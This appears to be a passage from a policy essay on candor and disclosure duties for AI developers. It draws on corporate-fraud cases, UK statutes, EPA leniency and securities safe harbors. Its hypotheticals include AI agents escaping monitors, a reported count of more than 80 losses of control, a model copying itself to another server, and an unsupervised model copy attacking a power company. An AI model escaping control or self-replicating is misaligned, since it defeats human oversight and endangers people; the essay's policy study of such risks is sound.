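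In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber again, in much the same way. According to McKeown's opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), they downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people from unencrypted files. Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and others tracked the hackers down and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement that described the break-in as security research, and Uber paid them $100,000. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted. In 2017 he told Uber's new chief executive that the hackers hadn't downloaded any data. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

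A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing the hackers' felony. A judge gave him three years' probation in 2023, according to the blogger Dissent's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear his petition on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), nearly ten years after the second breach.

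Sullivan argued on appeal that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything, and this is the part of the appeal that matters for a candor condition. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to decide whether someone without such a duty can obstruct an investigation by staying silent. Uber admittedly did have a duty to disclose, and the judges saw no realistic way for the jury to convict Sullivan without also finding that he had willfully caused Uber to break it. His petition to the Supreme Court didn't raise that issue. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) frames the petition's question as whether the jury instructions had properly explained the link between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding.

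A duty that names only the company can still expose its executives to prosecution. If the company has no duty, they can't be prosecuted on that basis. In California's view, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so an executive who had kept it quiet wouldn't have caused a breach of the law's reporting duty.

Sullivan's case was also unusually strong. To convict under the federal obstruction law he broke, prosecutors must prove that a proceeding was pending, that the defendant knew about it and that he acted with a corrupt purpose. Sullivan had testified in the proceeding, and the hackers had agreed to keep quiet in return for payment. Prosecutors will rarely have evidence like that against an engineer who leaves a bad result out of a routine report.

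### Mark Forkner and Boeing

In March 2022 a federal jury in Texas acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. Prosecutors had accused him of deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in which 346 people died. In November 2016, after MCAS behaved unexpectedly in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Prosecutors said he then withheld what he had learned. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat.

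Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't establish what Forkner understood. But it illustrates that a fraud trial is poorly suited to a company where one group changes the software and someone else describes it to the regulator. A strict duty to correct earlier statements would have let the FAA act against Boeing without having to determine what one pilot meant by a chat message.

### Jes Staley and the Barclays letter

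In August 2019, after press reports about the links between Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Britain's FCA asked the bank for a written assurance. Barclays first planned to send a letter from Staley, then decided to answer in its own name.

The Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley and The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) reproduces the reply, which the bank's chairman sent that October. The reply said that Staley "did not have a close relationship" with Epstein and that their last contact was "well before he joined Barclays in 2015." According to the FCA's case, Barclays had asked Staley to confirm that the wording was fair and accurate, and he had said he was comfortable with it.

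About a month later, JPMorgan, where Staley used to work, told the FCA that it had found relevant documents. The FCA made JPMorgan hand over the emails. In them, Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025). The two had also been in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015.

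The FCA banned Staley from senior financial jobs and proposed a fine of £1.8 million. In June 2025 the tribunal that hears challenges to FCA decisions upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million, because Barclays had since denied him deferred shares.

This case would have been much harder to prosecute as a crime. The FCA argued that Staley had been reckless, meaning that he knew the letter might mislead and unreasonably took that risk. It didn't have to prove that he intended to deceive anyone, and it didn't matter that another man had sent the letter. British senior managers also have a personal version of Principle 11's duty to volunteer information, so an executive can't argue, as Sullivan did, that the duty belonged only to the company.

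However, the ban didn't become final until July 2025, almost six years after the letter and nearly four years after Staley had left Barclays. The regulators had also fined him £642,430 in 2018 over how he responded to a whistleblower's letter, but he still approved the misleading letter the following year. The tribunal found that he'd had no reason to believe the emails would come out. If he thought the chance of discovery was close to zero, even a career-ending penalty would have done little to deter him.

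### Britain's offenses for technology companies

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* comes closest to a criminal candor law for AI. Under section 24, a self-driving car company commits an offense if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information it has a duty to provide. Information is relevant if it would affect a "reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the car is likely to travel. The company has a defense if it proves it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

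The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. A company can't go to prison, so these penalties matter only because the Act also makes individuals liable. The government may require the company to nominate a person, who must consent, to be responsible for its information. If the company commits the offense, so does the nominee, unless the nominee can prove due diligence. A senior manager who consents to the offense or connives in it is also guilty.

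A court deciding whether the nominee is guilty must ignore the company's own due-diligence defense. This is harsh, because a company that took every precaution could escape conviction while its nominee, who couldn't prove the same, went to prison.

The *Online Safety Act 2023*, which covers services such as social media, has a gentler form of personal liability. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can require the company to name a senior manager. That manager commits an offense if the company fails to comply and the manager "failed to take all reasonable steps" to prevent that.

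| | Nominated individual (Automated Vehicles Act) | Senior manager who consents or connives (Automated Vehicles Act) | Named senior manager (Online Safety Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company have done? | Given false safety information or withheld required information | The same | Failed to comply with a demand for information |
| Must the person have known? | No | Yes, in effect | No, but must have failed to take all reasonable steps |
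| Who has to prove whether the person took care? | The individual | Care is not the test | The prosecution, on the Act's wording |
| Must the person be senior? | The Act doesn't say so | Yes | Yes |
| In force? | Not at the end of May 2026 | Not at the end of May 2026 | Since January 10, 2024 |

RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that when a company commits certain child-safety offenses under the Act, its officers can also be liable if they consented, connived or were merely neglectful.

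Britain has started to license robotaxi services before bringing into force the offenses for lying about self-driving cars. The part of the Automated Vehicles Act that covers passenger permits took effect on May 15, 2026, without its civil sanctions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The government was still consulting on much of the rest of the Act until March, according to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*. No one has been convicted under section 24, so nobody knows how courts would treat a nominee who had trusted a colleague.

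### The person who signs or the person who writes?

A law that punishes whoever wrote the false statement is simple to apply, because the document usually has an author. But it is easy to evade, because a manager who knows a damaging fact can assign the drafting to someone who doesn't know it.

Officer certification puts the risk on a named senior person instead. In American financial reporting, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company have had to certify its annual and quarterly reports since 2002. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have set up controls that bring material information to their attention. The second statement is more useful for AI, because an officer who signs it can't safely avoid hearing bad news.

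For an AI developer, the officer could certify something like: "I asked the heads of testing, security and incident response in writing whether they know of any material fact missing from this report. Their signed answers are attached. I know of no such fact myself." If the report turned out to be incomplete, the regulator could see whether the officer had failed to ask or somebody had given a false answer, which it couldn't learn from a signature under "this report is accurate."

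### Scapegoats, scattered knowledge and reluctant recruits

People worry that companies will sacrifice an engineer to save themselves, and American settlements give some grounds for that worry. The Justice Department gave GM credit for having "terminated wrongdoers." The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gave Cruise similar credit for ensuring that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. An official described that settlement as holding Cruise "and its employees accountable," although the agreement was only with the company. In both cases the company ran the internal investigation and benefited from getting rid of the people it blamed. Those people may well have deserved to lose their jobs, but a company in that position has an obvious reason to blame people it can spare.

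Certification reduces this danger by naming the responsible person before anything goes wrong, but it works only if the law also specifies who that person can be. The British Act requires the nominee's consent but not any particular rank, so unless the regulations add a requirement, a company could nominate a junior employee who is afraid to refuse. An AI law should require a senior officer with access to every test result and the authority to hold back a report. It should also forbid the company from reimbursing the officer's fines, since shareholders would otherwise pay those too.

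Scattered knowledge is a stronger objection to criminal liability than to certification. When several teams each knew only some of the facts, a prosecutor who has to prove that one person had a guilty mind may fail, or may settle on whoever wrote the most quotable message. Prosecutors can win such cases, as when juries convicted two employees of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant of concealing facts from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But only the company could have put all the facts together, so it should bear the strict liability. Individuals should be liable only for what they knew, what they recklessly ignored or what they had personally promised to ask about.

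Personal liability could deter people from taking the job. Suppose a candidate thinks the post carries a 1% chance each year of a prosecution that would cost $10 million in legal fees and lost earnings. An extra $100,000 a year would cover that on average, and a frontier developer can easily afford it. Pay can't as easily compensate for the risk of prison. Some careful people would refuse at any salary, and the post might go to someone more willing to take risks. That is a good argument against the British nominee rule, under which an officer has to prove their own innocence. It is much weaker against a rule that punishes only officers who lied or didn't ask, because a careful person can comply with it.

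A ban has some advantages over prison. The regulator can impose it for recklessness, it can last one year or 20, and the company can't serve it on the officer's behalf. Prison makes more sense for destroying logs or knowingly lying about a serious danger.

### What would have happened to the Cruise paralegal?

The paralegal who wrote Cruise's one-day crash report says he hadn't heard about the dragging, but the deputy general counsel who approved it had. The designs treat these two people very differently:

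| Design | The paralegal | The lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary false-statement or obstruction crime | Not liable, because he didn't know | Liable only if prosecutors prove a deliberate falsehood |
| Strict liability for the author | Liable | Not liable, unless the law also covers approvers |
| Ban for recklessness, as in Staley's case | Safe, because he wasn't aware of the risk | At risk, if aware that the report might mislead |
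| Nominated individual, as in Britain | Liable only if Cruise had nominated him and he couldn't prove due diligence | Liable on the same terms, or as a senior manager who consented or connived |
| Senior officer certifies after written questions | Safe, if he answered honestly | Has to disclose the dragging or sign a false answer |

Strict liability for the author gives the worst result, because it punishes the one person involved who couldn't have written a better report. Criminal liability spares him but might not reach anyone else, because the lawyer may only have read the draft carelessly.

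Certification would probably have fixed the report itself. The director of systems integrity had described the car's second movement in a company chat nearly 11 hours before Cruise filed. A certifying officer who sent a written question to him and to the lawyer would have had two chances to learn about it. The question would need to be more specific than "Is there anything new?", given the misunderstanding that spoiled Cruise's ten-day report.

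Collecting signed answers takes time, and the first report after an accident is urgent. A regulator could accept an uncertified first report, marked as provisional, and require the officer to certify the full version a few days later.

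## Do strict penalties discourage developers from looking for problems?

A certifying officer can only report hazards that somebody at the company has found. If the law makes a developer report every hazard it discovers and then punishes it for the hazard, the developer may be safer not looking. It can skip the test and still file complete and accurate reports with the regulator, without lying or destroying any files.

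In a well-publicized example from the 1990s, the brewer Coors paid for a costly review of its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines, based on the company's own disclosure. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002), the state would never have known about the violations without Coors's investigation.

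Suppose a test of a new AI model costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard. Finding the hazard saves the developer $50 million, because it can fix the problem before an accident. But disclosing it costs $60 million in fines, delays and lawsuits. The average result of testing, in millions of dollars, is

0.1 × (50 − 60) − 1 = −2

so the developer doesn't test. It makes the same choice even if the accident would cost other people $500 million.

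### Testing under a duty to disclose

The "unraveling" argument about silent companies assumes that each company has a test result. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model companies that choose whether to pay for a test. The test is worth less to a company if disclosure is mandatory, because the company has to publish even a bad result, which it could keep quiet about if disclosure were voluntary.

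A duty to disclose also discourages testing, because it makes buyers less suspicious of companies that report nothing. Buyers suspect every silent company, including those that never tested, when companies are free to hide bad news. Once the law requires disclosure, they assume that a silent company has nothing to report and treat its product as average.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because voluntary disclosure helps in their model by leading companies to test more and publish the additional good news. Companies still hide the bad news that a safety regulator most needs. Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) had concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable, and an AI developer is in a seller's position.

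But companies in the later model can't make a product safer after learning how dangerous it is, whereas AI developers often can. The model therefore also leaves out the best argument on the other side. A developer that tests in secret and fixes what it finds still prevents accidents, and a disclosure duty that stops it from testing could leave those problems unfixed.

### When a bigger fine makes things worse

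*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains why raising the fine may not get companies to look for problems. A securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls will deter some fraud, but the recordings also give prosecutors evidence of any fraud that still happens, and the firm is liable for it.

In their example, a firm that doesn't monitor its staff has five employees who break the law, and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each violation. The firm therefore expects to pay one fine. If it monitors, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The firm now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Doubling the fine doubles the expected penalty either way, so the firm still won't monitor.

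Arlen and Kraakman's solution is a high fine with a large reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report. In their example, if the fine were $30 million and monitoring cost $3 million, the firm would start monitoring once the reduced fine fell below $18 million. They would keep a substantial fine even for firms that do all three, so that those firms still pay for the harm they cause.

The problem could be worse with AI agents. Employees behave better when they know the firm may catch them, which is why monitoring prevents two of the five violations. A monitor that only records what an AI agent does may not prevent any escapes until the developer acts on the records, and in the meantime it adds to the evidence against the developer.

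### Penalties for the hazard and penalties for hiding it

The $60 million in the first example is the cost of an honest report. It includes no penalty for concealment, because a company that reports the hazard never pays one. A regulator can therefore punish concealment more harshly without making honest testing more expensive.

However, the developer has a third option, which is to run the test, fix the hazard and tell nobody. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden result, in which case the developer pays the $60 million plus any penalty for hiding it. The table uses a penalty of $600 million, which is what a 60-day suspension would cost a developer that loses $10 million a day. The results are averages in millions of dollars:

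| Rules | Don't test | Test and report | Test and hide | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting costs $60 million, no penalty for hiding | 0 | −2 | +3.4 | Test and hide |
| Reporting costs $60 million, $600 million penalty for hiding | 0 | −2 | −2.6 | Don't test |
| Reporting costs $20 million, no penalty for hiding | 0 | +2 | +3.4 | Test and hide |
| Reporting costs $20 million, $600 million penalty for hiding | 0 | +2 | −2.6 | Test and report |
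| Reporting costs $60 million, $600 million penalty for hiding, and skipping the test costs $5 million on average | −5 | −2 | −2.6 | Test and report |

A harsh penalty for hiding results can discourage developers from looking for problems. If reporting stays expensive, a developer that would otherwise test in secret doesn't test at all. But once the cost of reporting falls to $20 million, the developer tests and reports under the same penalty. Leniency alone isn't enough, because without a penalty for hiding results, the developer still does best by keeping quiet.

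A regulator can reduce only the costs it controls. In this example, reporting has to cost less than $40 million for testing to be worthwhile for the developer. If $45 million of the original $60 million came from lawsuits and lost sales, the regulator could waive every penalty and the developer still wouldn't test. Keeping reports confidential might reduce some of those costs. A duty to test would help even if those costs stayed high.

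### Can the law require developers to look?

If testing is required, a developer can't save money by avoiding knowledge of problems. The last line of the table assumes that skipping the test costs $5 million on average. A $10 million fine would produce that average if the regulator noticed half of all missing tests. That detection rate is a reasonable hope, since a regulator can ask for a required test report and see that it doesn't exist.

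Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also make companies disclose the results. But regulators don't know enough to write perfect testing rules. American rules, for example, required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test fire resistance for 30 minutes, but not longer, and didn't have to test whether the smoke was toxic.

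An AI regulator would face the same difficulty. If it required a two-hour cyberattack test, a model that needs twenty hours to succeed would pass. The regulator could set a minimum list of tests and add to it whenever someone discovers a new hazard. Outside testers would also help, because they have less to lose from a bad result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbors for such testers, which would protect them from liability if they meet set conditions.

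A "should have known" standard covers some of what a list of tests would miss. It treats a company as knowing what a reasonably careful company would have found, whereas the NRC's duty to volunteer covers only what a company has identified. If the hazard exists in 10% of models, is later discovered in half of those, and brings a $100 million penalty for failing to find it, ignorance again costs the company $5 million per model on average.

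This standard works best when the warning signs are already in the company's files. If a developer's monitor raised 2,000 alerts and nobody read them, a judge can decide fairly easily that somebody should have. Judging whether a careful developer would have invented a new test is much harder, and after an accident, the missing test will look more obvious than it was. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that duties like this work badly if courts can't tell how much monitoring is enough. They still think even a poorly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

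### What did companies tell the EPA?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces fines for companies that report their own violations. Its fines have two parts: one recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the company. Under the Audit Policy, finalized in 1995, the EPA normally waives the whole gravity part if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. Companies that find a violation some other way can get the gravity part reduced by 75%. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

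Pfaff and colleagues compared these companies' disclosures under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with cases the EPA had pursued through ordinary enforcement. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those in ordinary enforcement. The average fine, before any leniency, was $5,674 under the policy, compared with $17,800 in the EPA's administrative cases and $527,236 in its civil court cases.

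In one case the EPA publicized, the telephone company GTE had failed to tell local authorities about batteries filled with sulfuric acid. The agency waived $2.38 million in gravity penalties, leaving GTE to pay $52,264.

The comparison doesn't show that the policy failed to make companies look harder, because nobody knows what they would have found without it. The policy also excludes violations that caused or may cause serious harm, which probably explains some of the difference. But that exclusion would be a serious flaw in a rule for AI, because the regulator most wants to hear about dangerous findings.

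Later research is more encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these companies, which seems justified. Some of them may have been improving anyway, since a badly run company has less reason to volunteer.

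Leniency may also work better when companies think they could get caught. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel, 2008) found that facilities that had recently faced greater scrutiny self-reported more. Other research on the Audit Policy found no evidence of this.

The amount of protection also matters. Several American states went further than the EPA by making environmental audits privileged, giving companies immunity for violations they reported, or both. Guerrero and Innes studied industries in different states from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it because companies had less reason to prevent pollution. For AI, this result favors reducing the penalty when a developer reports a hazard, rather than eliminating the penalty.

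### Pilots and nuclear plants

Aviation protects the individuals who report. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names before sharing its findings with the FAA. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it normally waives the penalty if the person reported the violation within ten days and hadn't broken the rule deliberately. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

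The huge number of reports the system has collected doesn't prove that it prevents accidents. Federal auditors noted in 2004 that neither the FAA nor NASA had a formal national program to evaluate its overall effectiveness. It is still a useful model for AI because employees' incentives matter as well as the company's. An engineer who accidentally gave an agent too much access may keep quiet to protect their job, even if the company would benefit from reporting the mistake. Giving that engineer limited immunity wouldn't require any leniency toward the company.

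The NRC is lenient toward the companies themselves. When it sets a fine for a serious violation, it normally considers whether the company found the problem and how well it fixed it. A company that gets credit for both usually pays nothing, while one that gets credit for neither can pay double the standard amount. The NRC can also waive the fine for an old design flaw if the company found it through a voluntary search and routine checks would probably have missed it. This is close to what AI needs, since it rewards a company for looking where nobody told it to. But nuclear plants also have inspectors and required tests, so we can't tell from their record how much of their searching is due to the leniency.

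### Is there a chill in AI?

The evidence from technology companies is anecdotal. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research into harm to children in virtual reality, and that its lawyers had helped control what researchers could study. Meta denied the accusation. Even if the researchers are right, the case concerns a consumer product rather than frontier AI. It is also weak evidence against a candor condition, because no regulator had a general right to see the results. A company can avoid research because it fears lawsuits and bad publicity, whether or not it has a duty to report.

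OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives other developers a more direct reason to be cautious about looking for problems. California's complaint included OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control, and a rival might conclude that it would be better off not keeping one. This is a guess about how companies will react.

Developers have commercial reasons to run many tests even if penalties are strict. They need to know how well a model writes code or finds security flaws before they can sell it for that work. Strict penalties would probably do the most to discourage research that has little value to customers, such as searching old logs for escapes that the monitor missed. A regulator should require or reward this kind of research first.

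### How companies can exploit leniency

Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that reducing penalties for companies that report their own misconduct can make misconduct more profitable and so lead to more harm.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $15 million by skipping a required test and launching early. The fine is $100 million, and the chance of getting caught is 20%. The expected fine is $20 million, more than the developer would gain, so it runs the test. Now suppose the regulator cuts the fine by 90% for anyone who confesses. The developer can skip the test, launch, confess, pay $10 million and keep $5 million.

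Under the EPA's method, a regulator can waive all of the punishment for a developer that confesses without letting it profit from breaking the rule. If $15 million of a $100 million fine takes back the developer's gain and the other $85 million is punishment, a developer that confesses pays only the $15 million, which is less than the $20 million it could expect to pay if it stayed silent.

But if the chance of getting caught falls to 10%, the expected fine for silence is only $10 million, so the developer skips the test and says nothing. Under Pfaff and colleagues' general rule for this kind of leniency, confessing pays only if the waived share of the fine exceeds the chance of escaping detection. Here the regulator waives 85%, and the chance of escape has risen from 80% to 90%. So even with generous leniency, the regulator still needs access to raw logs and other ways of catching companies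 that stay silent.

Pfaff and colleagues describe two other tricks. A company could turn off a smokestack's pollution filter every January and "discover" the problem in November, just before the EPA's December inspection. It could also report hundreds of trivial violations to distract officials from a serious one. An AI developer could similarly report hundreds of harmless software errors, and its regulator would have to check the reports against the logs.

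Leniency can also protect a company that hasn't stopped the violation. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It reported this through a program that normally spared airlines a fine if they disclosed a violation and stopped it. But Southwest kept flying some of the planes for days, and an FAA supervisor let it. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine a year later, after the case became a scandal.

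American prosecutors may already be too generous to companies. Coffee argues in *Crime and the Corporation* (2022) that deferred prosecution agreements and credit for failed compliance programs have created a system with more rewards than penalties, and that even record fines seldom affect a company's stock price. If the full penalty is small, a discount on it gives a company little reason to confess.

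An AI regulator could waive most of the penalty for a hazard if the developer reports it promptly, stops the dangerous activity, hands over the logs and gives up any profit from the violation. It could refuse leniency for a repeat of the same problem, a false statement or deliberate concealment. The reporting deadline should run from the first clear warning, such as an alert or an engineer's message, so that managers can't extend it by delaying a formal conclusion.

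## Should good-faith predictions about safety be protected?

Even a developer that tests carefully and reports everything it finds will sometimes be wrong about what a model will do. If the law punished every wrong prediction, it would punish honest developers along with dishonest ones. But developers could reassure people without checking anything if the law excused every sincere prediction. This has been a difficult problem in American securities law since the 1970s. The three state AI laws resemble an early approach in securities law, which was stricter than the current one.

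### Facts, opinions, predictions and promises

Cruise's crash report described something that had already happened, and it could either mention the dragging or leave it out. Much of what an AI developer tells a regulator is less certain. Its report on a new model can contain four kinds of statement:

| Kind | Example | What would make it dishonest? |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | "The model failed all 50 attempts to copy itself to another server." | The developer knows that one attempt succeeded |
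| Opinion | "We believe this model does not materially raise the risk of a biological attack." | It doesn't believe this, or it hides how little it did to find out |
| Prediction | "We expect our filters to block 99% of requests for weapons advice." | It expects them to block fewer |
| Promise | "We will withdraw the model if it escapes from a test environment." | It has no intention of doing so |

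A regulator with the raw logs can check the first statement immediately. The others can turn out wrong even if the developer sincerely believed them.

Suppose a developer releases 20 models and correctly estimates that each has a 5% chance of a serious escape. If the risks are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one model escapes. If one does, the developer's accurate report that an escape was unlikely will look like a lie.

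### How securities law protects forecasts

Until the early 1970s, the SEC barred companies from putting forecasts in their filings. The SEC's *Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* (1994) explains that the agency considered forecasts unreliable and thought unsophisticated investors would trust them too much. In 1979 the SEC adopted Rule 175, reproduced by LegalFix, which says a forecast doesn't count as fraudulent unless somebody shows that the company lacked a reasonable basis for it or didn't make it in good faith.

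Companies still complained about lawsuits. In 1995, *Senate Report 104-98* concluded that many refused to discuss their plans because a wrong forecast would inevitably get them sued. Congress passed a stronger safe harbor that year, but President Clinton vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he supported letting companies give honest forecasts without fear of unwarranted suits but worried that the bill would shut out real victims of fraud. Congress overrode the veto.

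The safe harbor, now in the U.S. Code, protects a company from private suits over a forecast if either of two tests is met:

- The company labels the statement as a forecast and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the outcome materially different.
- The investor fails to prove actual knowledge that the forecast was false or misleading. If the company itself made the forecast, the person with that knowledge must be an executive officer who made or approved it.

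Because passing one test is enough, a careless forecast with no warning is protected as long as the executive believed it. More controversially, Horwich argues that adequate warnings protect even a forecast that the speaker knew was false.

Congress excluded some forecasts from the safe harbor, including those in initial public offerings, takeover bids and formal financial statements. A company also loses the protection for three years after certain criminal convictions or an order against it for securities fraud. The safe harbor doesn't limit SEC enforcement or require a company to update a forecast.

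An AI developer couldn't use this safe harbor against a state attorney general, because it covers only private suits under federal securities law. It is relevant here because a legislature might copy it.

### Do the warnings tell anyone anything?

A developer could put "AI is a new technology and our models may behave unexpectedly" in every report it files. A more useful warning would be "The model failed in two-hour attacks, but we haven't tried longer ones, and real attackers will." A regulator who reads that knows which test to ask for next.

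The word "meaningful" is supposed to exclude the first kind of warning. In 2010 a federal appeals court found that warnings from American Express verged on boilerplate, partly because the company hadn't changed the wording after receiving worrying new information. American Express won anyway, because the investors hadn't alleged enough to show that its executives knew the forecast was false. Brinker (2012), in *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"*, argues that courts should read the warning test narrowly to protect investors. But a strict warning test has little effect if a company can still win because investors can't show that its executives knew the forecast was false.

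Warnings can also protect factual claims made alongside forecasts. FindLaw's *Application Of The Safe Harbor For Forward-Looking Statements* describes a 1999 decision in which an appeals court extended the safe harbor to statements that mixed forecasts with historical facts. That would be a bad rule for AI, because a developer could include a doubtful test result in a prediction and claim protection for both.

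### When an honest opinion misleads

Omnicare, a company that supplied medicines to nursing home residents, wrote in a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it had taken kickbacks. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued Omnicare too, but they didn't accuse it of lying about its beliefs.

In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But a company can still be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't hold. It can also be liable if the sentence contains a false fact, as in "I believe our TVs have the sharpest picture because we use a patented technology" when the technology isn't patented, or if a reasonable reader would be surprised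 by facts the company left out about how it formed the opinion.

The third way matters most for AI. According to the justices, a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" might mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers had told it the opposite. The company wouldn't have to mention that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones, because readers know opinions involve weighing conflicting evidence. A developer that calls its model safe would therefore mislead readers if it had barely tested the model, but probably not if one of seven engineers had doubts.

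Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed, arguing that people who rely on an expert's opinion also rely on the expert's judgment of how much investigation the question needs. He thought the majority's rule would let people attack any opinion that turned out wrong by saying the investigation behind it was inadequate.

His objection is stronger for AI than for legal advice, because nobody has settled how much testing is enough. But the developer gains from a low standard. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the minimum testing it expects developers to do before making common claims.

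The case involved a law that doesn't require proof of intent, but Mondaq reports that several appeals courts have since used the same approach in securities fraud cases. State courts interpreting an AI law wouldn't have to follow it, but they may find it useful, since such laws also ban misleading statements.

### The exception in the state AI laws

The bans on misleading statements in California, New York and Illinois exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances." The wording is identical in the texts from AGORA, the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

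A sincere but careless prediction doesn't qualify, although the 1995 safe harbor would protect it. Another, more lenient California law, reproduced on FindLaw, protects any forward-looking statement made in good faith in a social purpose corporation's special reports.

The AI exception is broader than the securities rule in another respect, because it also covers statements of present fact. A developer that misreported a test result because of an understandable software error could rely on the exception, but a nuclear company couldn't use good faith as a defense under the NRC's accuracy rule.

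The exception covers only what a developer says. It doesn't excuse a large developer for breaking a promise in its frontier AI framework, even one made sincerely, or for leaving a required assessment out of its transparency report.

None of the three laws specifies who must prove that a statement was reasonable. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in one place calls the clause an exemption, which a developer might have to prove. Elsewhere the committee calls it a clarification of what counts as false or misleading, which would probably leave the proof to the state.

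The SEC faced the same question in 1978. It proposed making companies prove that they had a reasonable basis for their forecasts, because the companies held the evidence and it feared investors would find it impossible to prove the opposite. Companies replied that this would discourage forecasts and might be worse than having no rule. As adopted, Rule 175 put the burden of proof on whoever challenges the forecast.

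An AI law should probably require the developer to prove that it had a good basis for its safety claim. The developer has the logs, and California's dispute with OpenAI over the state's subpoenas shows how hard it can be for a state to get them. A developer that had a good basis can also prove it easily if it kept its test records.

### One claim under both rules

Suppose a developer writes in the system card for a new model, the public report on its abilities and risks, "We expect that this model will not carry out a major cyberattack on its own." Three months later, a copy working without supervision breaks into a power company and damages $2 billion of equipment. The table shows how each rule would treat the claim if it applied:

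| What lay behind the claim | 1995 securities safe harbor | State AI exception |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran long and varied tests, and every attack failed | Protects it | Protects it |
| It ran only two-hour tests, though its engineers knew that attackers would take longer. Its executives sincerely believed the claim | Protects it, because no executive knew the claim was false | Probably doesn't, because the claim wasn't reasonable |
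| A twenty-hour attack had succeeded. The testing team knew the claim was wrong, but the executive who approved it didn't | Protects it, for the same reason | Probably doesn't, because a reasonable company would have asked the team |
| The executive knew the claim was false, but the system card warned specifically that longer attacks might succeed | May protect it, if the court accepts Horwich's argument | Doesn't, because the claim wasn't made in good faith |

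In the first case the developer might not need the exception, because the state would struggle to show that the claim was misleading when the developer made it.

The third case is the best reason not to copy the securities rule. That rule protects a company whose executives don't hear bad news, which is the opposite of what a candor condition is for.

### Will developers just say less about catastrophic risk?

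A developer can avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk by not discussing it at all. The state bans cover interviews and blog posts as well as official reports, so a cautious lawyer might tell researchers to avoid the subject in public. The public would then lose some of the frankest discussion of what these models could do.

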